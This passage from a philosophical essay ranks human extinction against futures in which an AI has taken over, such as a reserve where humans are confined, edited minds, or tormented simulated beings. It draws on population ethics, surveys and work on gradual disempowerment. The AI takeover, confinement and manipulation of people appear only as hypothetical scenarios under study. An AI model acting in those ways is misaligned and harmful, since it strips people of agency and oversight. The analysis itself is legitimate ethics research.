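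Ord argues against the lexical threshold view with a series of small steps. Pain can be ranked in levels from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If every level is only finitely worse than the one below, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. If there were 100 steps and each doubled the badness, agony would be about 10³⁰ times as bad. Since some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, a vast but finite amount should be able to outweigh agony. A supporter of the lexical view has to say that some barely noticeable increase in pain is infinitely worse, that one more pinprick can be infinitely worse, or that beyond some point no further happiness can improve the world by even a tiny fixed amount.

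Knutsson chooses something like the last of these. An online essay titled *Against negative utilitarianism* quotes his suggestion that happiness may add less and less value as it increases. If the total value of happiness could never exceed 100, for example, no amount could outweigh suffering worth −101, even without a sudden jump in the badness of pain. This would violate separability, because the value of a new happy life would depend on how many happy people there already were.

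The Center for Reducing Suffering accepts that a threshold might be sharp, and compares it with the line between a neutral state and a slightly bad one. Nearly everyone thinks that one faint pain is worse than any number of neutral states, although a faint pain is almost identical to a neutral state. The comparison is imperfect because neutral states have no value to add up, whereas each mild pain is a little bad. Still, a steep finite scale could lead to much the same verdicts as a lexical one. If agony is 10³⁰ times as bad as a pinprick, the two scales would differ in practice only for astronomically large populations.

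In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) looks for counterexamples to negative utilitarianism that do not apply equally to classical utilitarianism. In one, everybody could have a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. The alternative is a century of torture for one person and a century without pleasure or pain for everyone else. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so negative utilitarians would have to choose the torture.

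Lexical views avoid this result because they hold that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. Gustafsson therefore raises a different case against them. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, but one person also has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below the level that counts as severe. A lexical view with a sharp threshold favours the century of pain.

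In its *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that the threshold could be vague, and gives a counterexample to classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone lives for a century without pleasure or pain. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one extra tiny pleasure. If the population is large enough, the tiny pleasures together outweigh the one person's century of torture, so classical utilitarianism ranks the second outcome higher.

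Some misconfigured minds could have lives like these. Gustafsson replies to a similar case that we may be imagining the pleasures as too faint, since pleasures that matched the pains would make up for them. The Center objects that this assumes what classical utilitarians need to prove. Both sides have a point, depending on what "equally intense" means. If it means that the person would willingly accept the exchange, the lives are slightly good for the people living them, and only the one person's century of torture remains hard to accept. If it only describes how strong the feelings are, many people would reasonably refuse the exchange.

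Giving happiness and suffering equal weight also implies that an empty universe is a tragedy, because it could have contained so much happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes one by a former classical utilitarian who once accepted this conclusion but now rejects it.

### What people accept in surveys

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked people in the United States how much happiness it takes to offset suffering. In the first study, 474 participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some constantly felt as if they were falling in love, and the others felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought about 76 percent of the people had to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. When they considered the share of each life spent happy instead, the answer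 was 75 percent.

If the two feelings were equally strong, 75 percent would correspond to a k of 3. But torture may be more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues therefore told 278 other participants that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average answer fell to 62 percent, or a k of about 1.6. The most common answer was 51 percent.

The misconfigured minds future becomes worse than extinction when k exceeds 2.25, which lies between these two results. But another of the studies casts doubt on whether the answers reveal a weight at all. Its 356 participants used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with mild feelings at −1 and +1. When the happy people were only mildly happy and the unhappy ones suffered extremely, participants wanted 82 percent to be happy. Taken literally, the scale implies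 that even with equal weight, more than 99 percent would have to be happy for the happiness to balance the suffering. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, equal weight requires only about 1 percent, but participants wanted 62 percent. They seem to have considered the number of happy people at least as much as how happy they were.

The results also depend on the question asked. In a further study, 369 participants rated the effect of adding one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person to a world, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). For an empty world, the average was 5.64 for the happy person and 2.38 for the unhappy one, almost equally far from the neutral 4. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a comparison with clean extinction, and it supports giving happiness and suffering equal weight. But on a scale that ends at "much worse", participants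 could not express the belief that no number of good lives could offset a tortured one.

Participants asked to choose between civilizations of one billion and ten billion people also strongly preferred the smaller one if everyone was unhappy, and slightly preferred it even if everyone was happy. Some worried about overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out. If these answers reflect considered values, extra happiness stops mattering at large scales while extra suffering still matters. That would count heavily against a near miss that filled galaxies with a mixture of happy and unhappy lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws a similar conclusion.

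Unjournal reviewers of the study asked whether people would give the same answers after seeing more options or learning about the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. Their question is reasonable because some participants thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world as long as this raised average welfare.

*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the surveyed weight to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and the total for today's population is negative. Someone who uses such a weight to rank misconfigured minds below extinction may therefore have to rank the present world below extinction too.

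Smaller studies have produced much more extreme answers. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which 14 people were asked whether they would press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and 13 said that no number of people receiving pleasure would change their minds. In an informal survey by Tomasik, about 45 percent of 99 respondents said they would not endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. Neither sample is large enough to show what most people think. The button question also involved harming somebody else, and a person might refuse to press it while agreeing that the result would be better overall.

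### Risking agony for somebody else's benefit

Someone can object to hurting one person for another's pleasure without a view about how welfare adds up. Knutsson (2025) builds an argument on this kind of objection in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, using ideas from the ethics of risk.

Suppose a badly injured person will have chronic pain without urgent treatment. Driving them to the hospital a little faster than usual seems right, even though it slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. But driving that way only to make somebody's pleasure more intense seems wrong. Knutsson calls a benefit "pure" if it does not reduce anything bad, and holds that imposing a risk of great harm for a pure benefit is especially hard to justify. Imposing the risk is worse still if the people at risk have not consented and will not receive the benefit, or if the people who decide are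 the ones who gain.

Creating a vast future for the sake of its happiness has most of these features. The people who might suffer in it cannot consent. They also would not have had a fair chance of a wonderful life, because a future that goes well would probably contain entirely different people. If the future goes badly, the happy people who were supposed to justify the risk would never exist. Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction or create a flourishing future should generally also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it. In other work, Knutsson goes further and holds that it is always wrong to try to increase positive welfare at the expense of more suffering.

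The risk argument supports much the same practical conclusion as the lexical view without adding up welfare. It concerns what we may do to people, not how good the results are, so it does not show that a distorted survival is worse than extinction. Someone who ranked misconfigured minds above extinction could still think it wrong to risk creating them. Like the lexical view, the argument applies to more than near misses, because ordinary parents also expose children to a risk of terrible suffering without their consent. Knutsson accepts that enabling new generations enables their suffering. But the objection grows stronger with the size and severity of the risk, so a project that could lead to a sign flip is far harder to justify than having a child.

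Preventing extinction would save everyone alive from being killed, however, so it is not a pure benefit. Building an AI that is more likely to spare humans, at some risk of a near miss, is therefore more like the drive to the hospital than the drive for pleasure. Knutsson treats each death from extinction as a personal disaster. But he finds it somewhat selfish for a group to secure its own survival this way, because the people who would be saved are making the decision and the future people who might suffer have no say in it. He also doubts that extinction involves any loss beyond the deaths and suffering it causes. On his view, ten billion deaths that leave nobody alive are worse than ten million only because more people die.

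## How bad extinction is in itself

Knutsson's doubt is about D, the model's term for whatever is bad about extinction but not about distorted survival. If extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it causes, D is fairly small for a quick and painless extinction, and even a mildly bad future could be worse than extinction. If extinction also destroys something of great value, survival could be the better outcome even when most of the survivors' lives go badly.

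### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres separates going extinct, the process by which humanity dies out, from being extinct, the permanent condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will, but they disagree about whether being extinct is bad.

On equivalence views, human extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it, so it would not be bad at all if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because the world loses something such as future happiness, art or moral agents. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct is better than continuing to exist. Most pro-extinctionists still oppose killing anyone to bring about extinction, and Benatar accepts only an extinction in which people stop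 having children.

Torres illustrates the disagreement with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Almost everyone thinks it gets worse with each death. When the last person dies, an equivalence theorist thinks it stops getting worse, a further-loss theorist thinks it suddenly gets much worse, and a pro-extinctionist thinks things have started to improve.

The table shows how each family of views would tend to compare the five test cases with clean extinction, if the AI spares the people alive when it takes over.

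| Future | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Pro-extinctionist views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | worse | worse, unless the further loss is enormous | worse |
| Misconfigured minds | worse if the miserable lives outweigh what living people gain | better if the further loss is large enough | worse |
| Edited humans | better if people survive the edit and their lives are good | depends on whether the edit destroys the same thing as extinction | worse once enough new people exist |
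| Endless best day | better for people alive now | better, but only slightly if the loss is of progress | better for people alive now |
| Reserve | better for people alive now | better | better at first, worse once enough people are born there |

Equivalence theorists think the absence of future people is no loss, so they have little reason to count happy new people in favour of survival. They judge survival by how the future goes for people alive now and by whether the AI creates anyone whose life is miserable.

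### The loss that both futures share

The best-known further loss is that of future generations. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 percent was much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might have a very long and very good future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote a conservative estimate by Bostrom that this future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length.

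If each of those people had a lifetime welfare of +50, the total would be 5 × 10¹⁷. Clean extinction loses all of it. A reserve where ten billion people live over its whole history, each with a lifetime welfare of +5, keeps 5 × 10¹⁰, so it loses all but one part in ten million. Someone who thinks extinction is terrible because of this loss should think the reserve is almost as terrible. The loss is a strong reason to prevent both outcomes, but it does not help to rank them.

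Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a definition that treats extinction and bad survival in the same way. An existential catastrophe would be any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. If a flourishing future is 100 units better than extinction, then survival in a reserve that is one unit better than extinction loses 99 percent of that value, and a distorted survival that is 20 units worse than extinction loses 120 percent.

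D must therefore come from something that distorted survival preserves. The candidates are the lives of people alive now, their unfinished projects, the value of humanity's existence, the presence of moral agents and the chance of recovery.

### The people who would die

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, since we are not there to experience it. Someone who accepts this and also holds an equivalence view would find nothing bad about clean extinction, so D would be zero. Handfield replies in *A good exit* that death harms people if they would otherwise have enjoyed enough benefits without too many harms, so how much a death harms someone depends on what would have happened instead.

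Mogensen discusses a problem that the philosopher Jeff McMahan raised for such comparisons. Suppose a bus hits and kills a young woman. If the crash had not quite killed her, she might have lived for a few more weeks with terrible injuries, and comparing her death with that outcome would suggest that it was hardly a loss. McMahan proposes that we instead imagine there had been no crash. Mogensen recommends doing the same for extinction, by imagining that there had been no threat, rather than one that narrowly failed to kill everyone.

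This is a sensible way to judge how tragic extinction would be, but the ranking compares extinction only with life under the AI, so the relevant loss is the years people would have lived under it. If eight billion people would each have gained 2 units of welfare in a comfortable reserve, D includes 16 billion units, unless the sum already counts those years. If the AI would have tormented them all, this part of D is negative, because death spares them the torment.

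The deaths add nothing to D if the AI kills everyone in both futures, as it would if it replaced us with Habryka's idealised humanlike beings.

The way people die might also matter. Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, separates the value of extinction itself from the value of the process that brings it about, which depends on suffering, consent, design, legitimacy and reversibility. In one scenario, a misaligned AI takes control of weapons of mass destruction and accidentally wipes out humanity, and billions die in agony. In another, a small group releases an odourless gas that instantly kills everyone, including the group. Clean extinction is painless, like the gas scenario, and unplanned, like the AI scenario.

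Clean extinction and distorted survival differ little in consent or legitimacy, since people agree to neither and the AI has no rightful authority to impose either. Intent might even count against survival, because a near-miss AI edits or confines people on purpose, while an indifferent AI kills them as a side effect.

Suffering makes more difference. Suppose that dying in agony lowers the welfare of each of eight billion people by 3 units, beyond the years they lose. Using this extinction as the benchmark instead of a painless one raises D by 24 billion. In the earlier example of misconfigured minds, with c = 2 and k = 1.5, the sum was −6 billion. That future is worse than a painless extinction if D is otherwise zero, but much better than the painful one, provided that the AI does not kill people in the same way before creating the new minds.

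### Unfinished projects

In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that in one sense the survival of humanity matters more to us than our own. We care about many things despite knowing that we will die, but they would stop seeming worthwhile if we learned that humanity would soon disappear. A cancer researcher or a campaigner for political reform, for example, depends on later people to carry on the work. James Lenman compares the prospect of being the last generation to the situation of a couple who planned to have children and discover that they cannot.

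Handfield considers this the strongest kind of reason to prolong the species. It applies mostly to the final few generations, because extinction five thousand years from now would do little damage to the projects people are pursuing today.

Clean extinction happens too quickly for anyone to despair about it, but survivors in a reserve might live for decades knowing that humanity would never again decide anything important. Despair is usually a reason to think extinction is bad, but here it would make survival worse. Handfield points out that what matters may be having a future, not just believing in one. If so, people whom an AI kills without warning are also harmed by losing their projects, although they never learn of the loss.

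Whether survival would save those projects depends on the project and the future. People in a reserve could pass on a language, a religion or a family's recipes, so someone who cares most about such traditions has good reason to prefer the reserve to extinction. They could not complete a campaign for self-government. In the endless best day, nobody would finish anything that took longer than a day. An edited person might survive but abandon the project, as Ines abandoned her history of the town.

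S. J. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek argue that we owe it to past people to keep humanity going, because some of them made great sacrifices for later generations, and those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later people exist and have lives worth living. Humans living in a comfortable reserve might satisfy this condition, but they would not have the freedom that some of those people died to give them.

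Other people care less about individual projects than about humanity's achievements. Parfit described a view on which the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world matter most, and extinction is terrible because the greatest achievements are still to come. An AI that froze its captives' culture would prevent much of this progress, though they might still write fine novels. Mogensen finds it more plausible to average such achievements than to add them up, which could be a reason to prefer a shorter history to a longer one that ends in comfortable but unremarkable lives. If human lives had so far averaged 10 on some scale of achievement and lives in the reserve averaged 4, each new generation there would lower the average.

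Handfield adds that the only alternative to extinction now is extinction later, because the universe will not support life forever. The reserve will also have a last generation, whose projects will come to a halt. But an asymmetry still favours delay, because the people who would otherwise have been last see their projects continue, and the new last generation would not have existed without the delay.

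This kind of reason doesn't depend on how well the new people's lives go. Handfield therefore adds an impartial principle that it is better for a population not to exist if all its members would fall below some sufficiently low level of welfare. The principle can conflict with these reasons, because people in a declining reserve could have good reason to want grandchildren even though the grandchildren's lives would be bad enough to make the world worse. Handfield thinks such conflicts become more likely the longer our species lasts.

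### Humanity's own value

Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a natural wonder, because of capacities such as rational thought, moral sensitivity and the appreciation of music. When something is valuable in this way, we should want it to last, but we need not want more of it. This would explain why many people want humanity to continue for a very long time but do not want as many people as possible to be alive at once.

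Frick thinks we should want humanity to flourish, not merely survive, and one that "grimly soldiers on" falls short of that. He also imagines a series of separate human generations, each starting from scratch and knowing nothing of the one before, and thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be gone in that case. The endless best day comes close to this if the AI erases everyone's memory each night.

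In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns uses several cases to test when humanity has ended even though people are still alive. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps a single couple who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, for example under a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity has ended in all three, because humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

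By that definition the sign flip ends humanity, and so would an edit that removed people's curiosity and capacity for reflection. Humanity's value would be lost in these futures as well as in extinction, so it would add nothing to D. People in the reserve would keep their bodies, their reason and some of their culture, so whether humanity survives there depends on whether captives can flourish. The more we require for humanity to count as surviving, the fewer distorted futures preserve its value.

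Mogensen relates Frick's idea to the philosopher G. A. Cohen's conservatism, the view that we have reason to keep valuable things even if we could replace them with something better. A conservative would presumably judge whether humanity had survived by how closely later people resembled us in mind and body. For a conservative, editing would therefore be especially objectionable, because it would replace humanity as it is with a version that suits the AI.

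Mogensen also doubts that conservatism can justify preserving a humanity that suffers too much. Cohen wanted to keep things that are valuable on the whole, and a future with more suffering than happiness would be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. The inference is weaker when an AI causes the suffering, because being tormented by an AI is not evidence that people are less valuable. But prolonging their torment would still be a strange way to honour their value.

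*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) argues against all views on which human survival has value beyond the welfare of future people, including Frick's, Scheffler's and the view that we owe survival to the past. Most people would think an endless future in which everyone's life is barely worth living is better than extinction. But those lives could be made barely not worth living, one at a time, until every life is slightly bad. Defenders of these views would presumably accept that this last future is worse than extinction, so they have to say where the ranking changed.

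If the ranking of survival and extinction changes as soon as total welfare becomes negative, humanity's special value is tiny, because it makes no difference except when good and bad lives balance exactly. If the ranking changes later, Fanciullo sees no principled reason for choosing one point over another. Some philosophers might say there is a range in which neither outcome is better, but they would then have to say where that range ends and survival becomes worse. Fanciullo concludes that we should care about preventing extinction only for the sake of future people's welfare.

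The argument shows that nobody knows how large humanity's value is, but not that it is zero. Similarly, people who care about both honesty and kindness cannot say exactly how much of one they would give up for the other. But anyone who appeals to humanity's value to defend a bad survival should be able to say roughly how bad a survival it could justify.

If humanity's value depends on how long it lasts and not on how many people there are, D should grow with time but not with population. Suppose each century of human existence is worth 2 billion units, with c at zero and k at 1. A reserve with ten billion people per century, each with welfare of −0.1, loses 1 billion units a century, so it is better than extinction however long it lasts. With 100 billion people per century at the same level, it loses 10 billion and is worse than extinction from the start. Humanity's value might therefore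 make a small, slightly unhappy reserve better than extinction, but not a near miss that filled galaxies.

Greedy neutrality is a further problem for anyone who values humanity in this way and also thinks that adding people with good lives is neutral. Mogensen points out that the neutral lives could cancel out humanity's own value. Suppose every lifetime welfare from 0 to 4 is neutral and the reserve adds ten billion people at +2. Those lives then contribute between +20 billion and −20 billion, depending on which critical level in that range is used. If humanity's survival is worth another 5 billion, the reserve is still worse than extinction at the higher critical levels. It would be better at every level only if humanity's survival were worth more than 20 billion.

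### Moral agents and the chance of recovery

In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Ord says he speaks of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and can decide to do what is best. Without us, he thinks, nothing would push the world towards what is just. Hans Jonas also thought that humans give morality a foothold in the universe, because they are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for their actions.

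Captives in a reserve could still keep promises, share food and look after one another, so Jonas's idea gives some reason to prefer the reserve to extinction. Ord's idea gives less reason, because the captives could no longer influence the wider world. If an AI removed people's capacity for guilt or moral reflection but left them alive and happy, neither idea would favour survival.

Ord counts any new kind of moral agent as part of humanity. A near-miss AI that responds to moral reasons, even imperfectly, may be such an agent, unlike a paperclip maximizer, which cares only about paperclips. That would be a reason to prefer the near miss to extinction by a paperclip maximizer, even if no humans survived the near miss.

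The possibility of recovery can make a much larger difference. Greaves notes that people living just after a global totalitarian takeover could not be certain it was permanent, and the same is true of an AI takeover. The misconfigured minds have a sum of −6 billion. If recovery would lead to the flourishing future of 10¹⁶ people at +50, which is worth 4.8 × 10¹⁷ with c at 2, then a chance of recovery greater than one in 80 million would make the takeover better than extinction in expectation.

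The loss of the future, which had seemed to cancel out, counts in this calculation because extinction rules out recovery while survival may not. This affects how we should judge a takeover whose ending we do not know, but not the ranking of outcomes, since recovery and permanent captivity are different outcomes. However, a superintelligent AI might leave no realistic chance of recovery, and its goals might change for the worse. On the same scale, a tiny chance that a mild reserve became a galaxy filled with torment could make survival worse than extinction.

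### Views on which only harm to someone counts

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Jan Narveson concluded from such a view that we have no duty to keep humanity going. In earlier work, Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction did no involuntary harm to people now alive, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. Both views can still condemn an AI that kills everyone, because it harms the people it kills.

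The strictest person-affecting views agree with Heyd that nobody is harmed by coming into existence. This causes trouble with near misses, because if an AI kills everyone and then creates billions of minds in constant agony, these views cannot rank that outcome below extinction alone.

Many people are therefore neutral about adding happy lives but think that adding a miserable one makes the world worse. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry. On a simple reading, it makes misconfigured minds worse than extinction, because the nine billion good lives add no value and the billion people at −20 make the future worse. The philosopher Nils Holtug used similar reasoning to argue that the asymmetry favours human extinction in general, because some future people would surely be miserable.

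Mogensen replies that this reasoning overlooks greedy neutrality. Suppose Afryea will live at welfare level 5 whatever happens, and two other people might also exist. In the first future, both live at 1. In the second, one lives at −1 and the other at 5. The second seems better, because one person's gain of 4 outweighs the other's loss of 2. If adding two people at 1 is neutral, a world with only Afryea is not better than the first future. It therefore cannot be better than the second either, even though the second adds a miserable life and a supposedly neutral one.

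The asymmetry thus shows neither that misconfigured minds are worse than extinction nor that they are better. It is more favourable to a mild reserve than a critical level of 5 is, since with that level later generations at +4 eventually made the reserve worse than extinction. If adding people at +4 is neutral, those generations do not count against the reserve, although they might still cancel out what the survivors gained.

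### What an indifferent AI leaves behind

Clean extinction leaves a universe without sentient beings, but an AI that killed everyone might not. Greaves observes that if an AI without feelings of its own destroyed humanity and then created large numbers of beings with very good lives, this need not be an existential catastrophe. On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes the opposite case, in which a paperclip maximizer runs simulations of minds in pain. The forum post *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues more generally that the value of preventing extinction depends partly on what would replace us.

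The model can include this with a term R for the value of whatever the AI leaves behind, by the same rules as other lives. Distorted survival is then worse than extinction when

Σ v(w) − aN < R − D

In the benchmark, R is zero. With c = 2 and k = 1.5, a billion simulated people at −20 give an R of −33 billion, so misconfigured minds at −6 billion would be a much better outcome. If the AI instead creates ten billion contented digital workers at +5, R is +30 billion, the same as for a reserve of ten billion humans at +5 with no agency loss.

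Someone who prefers the reserve to the workers needs a reason to care that the happy beings are human. Bostrom and Ord see no special value in our species, and Derek Shiller argues that if artificial beings would live much better lives, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. Finneron-Burns disagrees. She suggests that our kinship with other humans matters to us even if it does not matter from the point of view of the universe, and concludes that intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction. That seems too strong if the other beings can feel, because their happiness or misery matters whether or not they are human.

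The benchmark also assumes that extinction is bad enough to be a useful comparison. Greaves notes that this is disputed, because some people hold person-affecting views, some give great priority to suffering, and some think that our treatment of animals makes our existence bad overall. People who do not think extinction is very bad would probably still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, but they need another standard to say how bad it is. A pro-extinctionist thinks that life today is already worse than extinction, so calling a near miss worse than extinction adds little. Comparing the near miss with the present world would be more informative.

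Pro-extinctionists who object to what humans do to nature might not welcome clean extinction, because a paperclip maximizer would destroy every ecosystem on Earth along with us. An AI that confined humans to a reserve and left the rest of the planet alone would stop most of the damage humans do to nature without killing anyone.

### What people think of extinction

Schubert and colleagues asked 183 people in the United States whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 percent said yes. Participants who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse. On average, participants were close to neutral about whether a new happy person makes the world better (4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7).

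Schubert and colleagues then adapted Parfit's comparison for 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the gap between the first and second or between the second and third was larger. Choosing the gap between the second and third meant that they thought extinction was uniquely bad. Other participants saw a changed version of the question.

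| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most people seem to focus on the deaths unless something draws their attention to the future. Among Americans, the result for the infertility version, which involves no deaths, was not significantly different from the result for the basic version, so it is less clear that removing the deaths changes their minds. In both countries the promise of a utopia had the largest effect, but distorted survival would not be a utopia. If these participants judge extinction by what it prevents, most may think it much less bad when the alternative is permanent captivity.

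In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. Most said it would be bad: 69 percent of 185 Americans in one sample, 66 percent of 251 Americans in another, and 70 percent of 143 people in China. Between 21 and 27 percent said neither, and fewer than 10 percent said it would be good.

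Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both would be bad. This is compatible with an equivalence view, since a painless extinction can still kill everyone. But the reasons they endorsed most strongly included the pain of the dying, the loss of all human progress, and a duty to protect future generations, and the last two suggest a loss beyond the deaths themselves. A reserve might preserve much of the progress people have already made, but an AI that kept future generations captive would hardly be protecting them.

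## Whether lost agency is a harm of its own

The reserve is a good test of whether captivity is bad in itself, because little else is wrong there. Suppose the AI keeps ten billion people safe, healthy and content, each with a lifetime welfare of +5. They choose what to cook, whom to marry and which songs to sing, but the AI decides how many of them there will be, how far they may travel and what happens to the rest of the universe, and they can never change that.

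With the critical level c at zero, their lives add 50 billion to the sum, so the reserve is better than extinction unless the agency loss, a, is more than 5 per person. Whether a could be that large depends on what the captives have lost and whether extinction would also have taken it from them.

### What the captives have lost

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. Domination means someone has illegitimate power over you. Incapacitation means you can no longer build a flourishing life, for instance because you cannot get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means humans no longer influence how civilisation develops.

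Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their good.

One kind of disempowerment can occur without the others. Bales imagines that AI systems take over the rest of the Milky Way and leave Earth to us, either because they care a little about human flourishing or because our weapons deter an attack. Humans could then run their own flourishing society on Earth but would have no say in what happened across the galaxy. Bales accepts that some would not call this disempowerment and mostly sets aside how bad each kind would be.

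| Future | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep Earth, AI runs the galaxy | none, if people can deter the AI | none | almost complete |
| Reserve | yes | partial | complete |
| Edited humans | yes | depends on the edit | complete |
| Sign flip | yes | complete | complete |
| Clean extinction | none once everyone is dead | complete | complete |

Bales notes that extinction would plausibly disenfranchise humanity too, because people who do not exist have little or no influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise treats the permanent loss of agency as a broad event that may overlap with extinction. Survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it, so temporary dependence on AI does not count. Of Bales's three kinds of disempowerment, extinction would end only domination.

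### Classing disempowerment with extinction

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence without any AI seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they depended on people's participation. If AI can do nearly everything better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies and countries that keep people in charge would lose ground to those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence an existential catastrophe because it would be global and permanent.

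Kulveit and colleagues warn of two harms, which affect the ranking differently. People could lose the resources they need to live well, which would lower w, or the resources they need to live at all, which would lead to extinction. They also think that losing control would be a huge loss of human potential even if quality of life did not fall. But extinction destroys that potential too, so this second harm does not help to rank the two outcomes.

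Other writers put extinction and lost agency in a single category. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument by Cappelen and colleagues in which AI "destroys humanity" if it is responsible for extinction, near-extinction, or a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. Like the label "existential catastrophe", this category does not rank the outcomes it includes.

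A well-known survey has the same limitation because it asked about extinction and disempowerment together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports how likely AI researchers thought it was, in the fall of 2023, that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent among the 1,321 people asked the most general version of the question, 10 percent among the 661 asked about a failure to control advanced AI, and 5 percent among the 655 asked about the next hundred years.

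A researcher who thought extinction had a 9 percent chance and severe disempowerment had a 1 percent chance would have answered 10 percent, and so would one who swapped those numbers. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether living on a comfortable reserve counted as severe disempowerment. The answers therefore cannot show how AI researchers rank the two outcomes.

### Why agency might matter

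Some people value agency only for its effects. People usually know their own interests better than their rulers do, and rulers who answer to nobody tend to neglect those interests. According to *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that freedom is also necessary for other goods, such as justice and democracy. If agency matters only because it makes lives go better, an AI that took away the captives' agency but made their lives go just as well would not have harmed them. On this account a is zero, and any fear or boredom that captivity causes counts toward w.

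Agency may instead be part of what makes a life good for the person living it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people let an AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, and so become "happy slaves". It argues that people who cannot determine their own goals have lives without coherent meaning. On this account, a is still zero, but +5 overstates the captives' welfare. If freedom is worth 3 units to each of them, their welfare is +2.

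Definitions of lost agency often mix the two accounts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, lists three possible results: people might feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become mentally enfeebled. A contented captive would not feel disempowered but would still have lost the ability to shape a fulfilling life.

Captivity could also be bad without being bad for the captives. Many people object to a kind owner keeping a slave, and would still object if they were sure the slave's life went exactly as well as a free person's. Only this account requires a to be positive.

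Someone who holds that lost agency is a harm of its own must also decide whether the loss falls on each captive or on humanity as a whole. The model assumes it falls on each captive, so the total loss grows with the population. If the harm is that a species capable of governing itself no longer does so, the loss might instead be a fixed amount, such as 20 billion. A reserve of one billion people at +5 each would then total −15 billion, which is worse than extinction, while a reserve of ten billion would total +30 billion, which is better. It seems strange that an AI could make up for humanity's captivity by breeding more captives.

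It is easy to count the same loss twice. The table assumes that each of the ten billion people loses 3 units through captivity, with c at zero and no extra weight on suffering.

| Where the loss is counted | Sum |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, because captivity has no bad effects | +50 billion |
| In welfare, which falls to +2 | +20 billion |
| Apart from welfare, with a = 3 | +20 billion |
| In both | −10 billion |

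The reserve is worse than extinction only in the last row, which mistakenly counts the loss of agency twice. Someone who also raised c because a captive's life seemed barely worth adding would count it a third time. To avoid this, we can suppose that the captives' lives are at +5 after counting everything good or bad for them, including their lack of freedom. Any remaining objection belongs in a.

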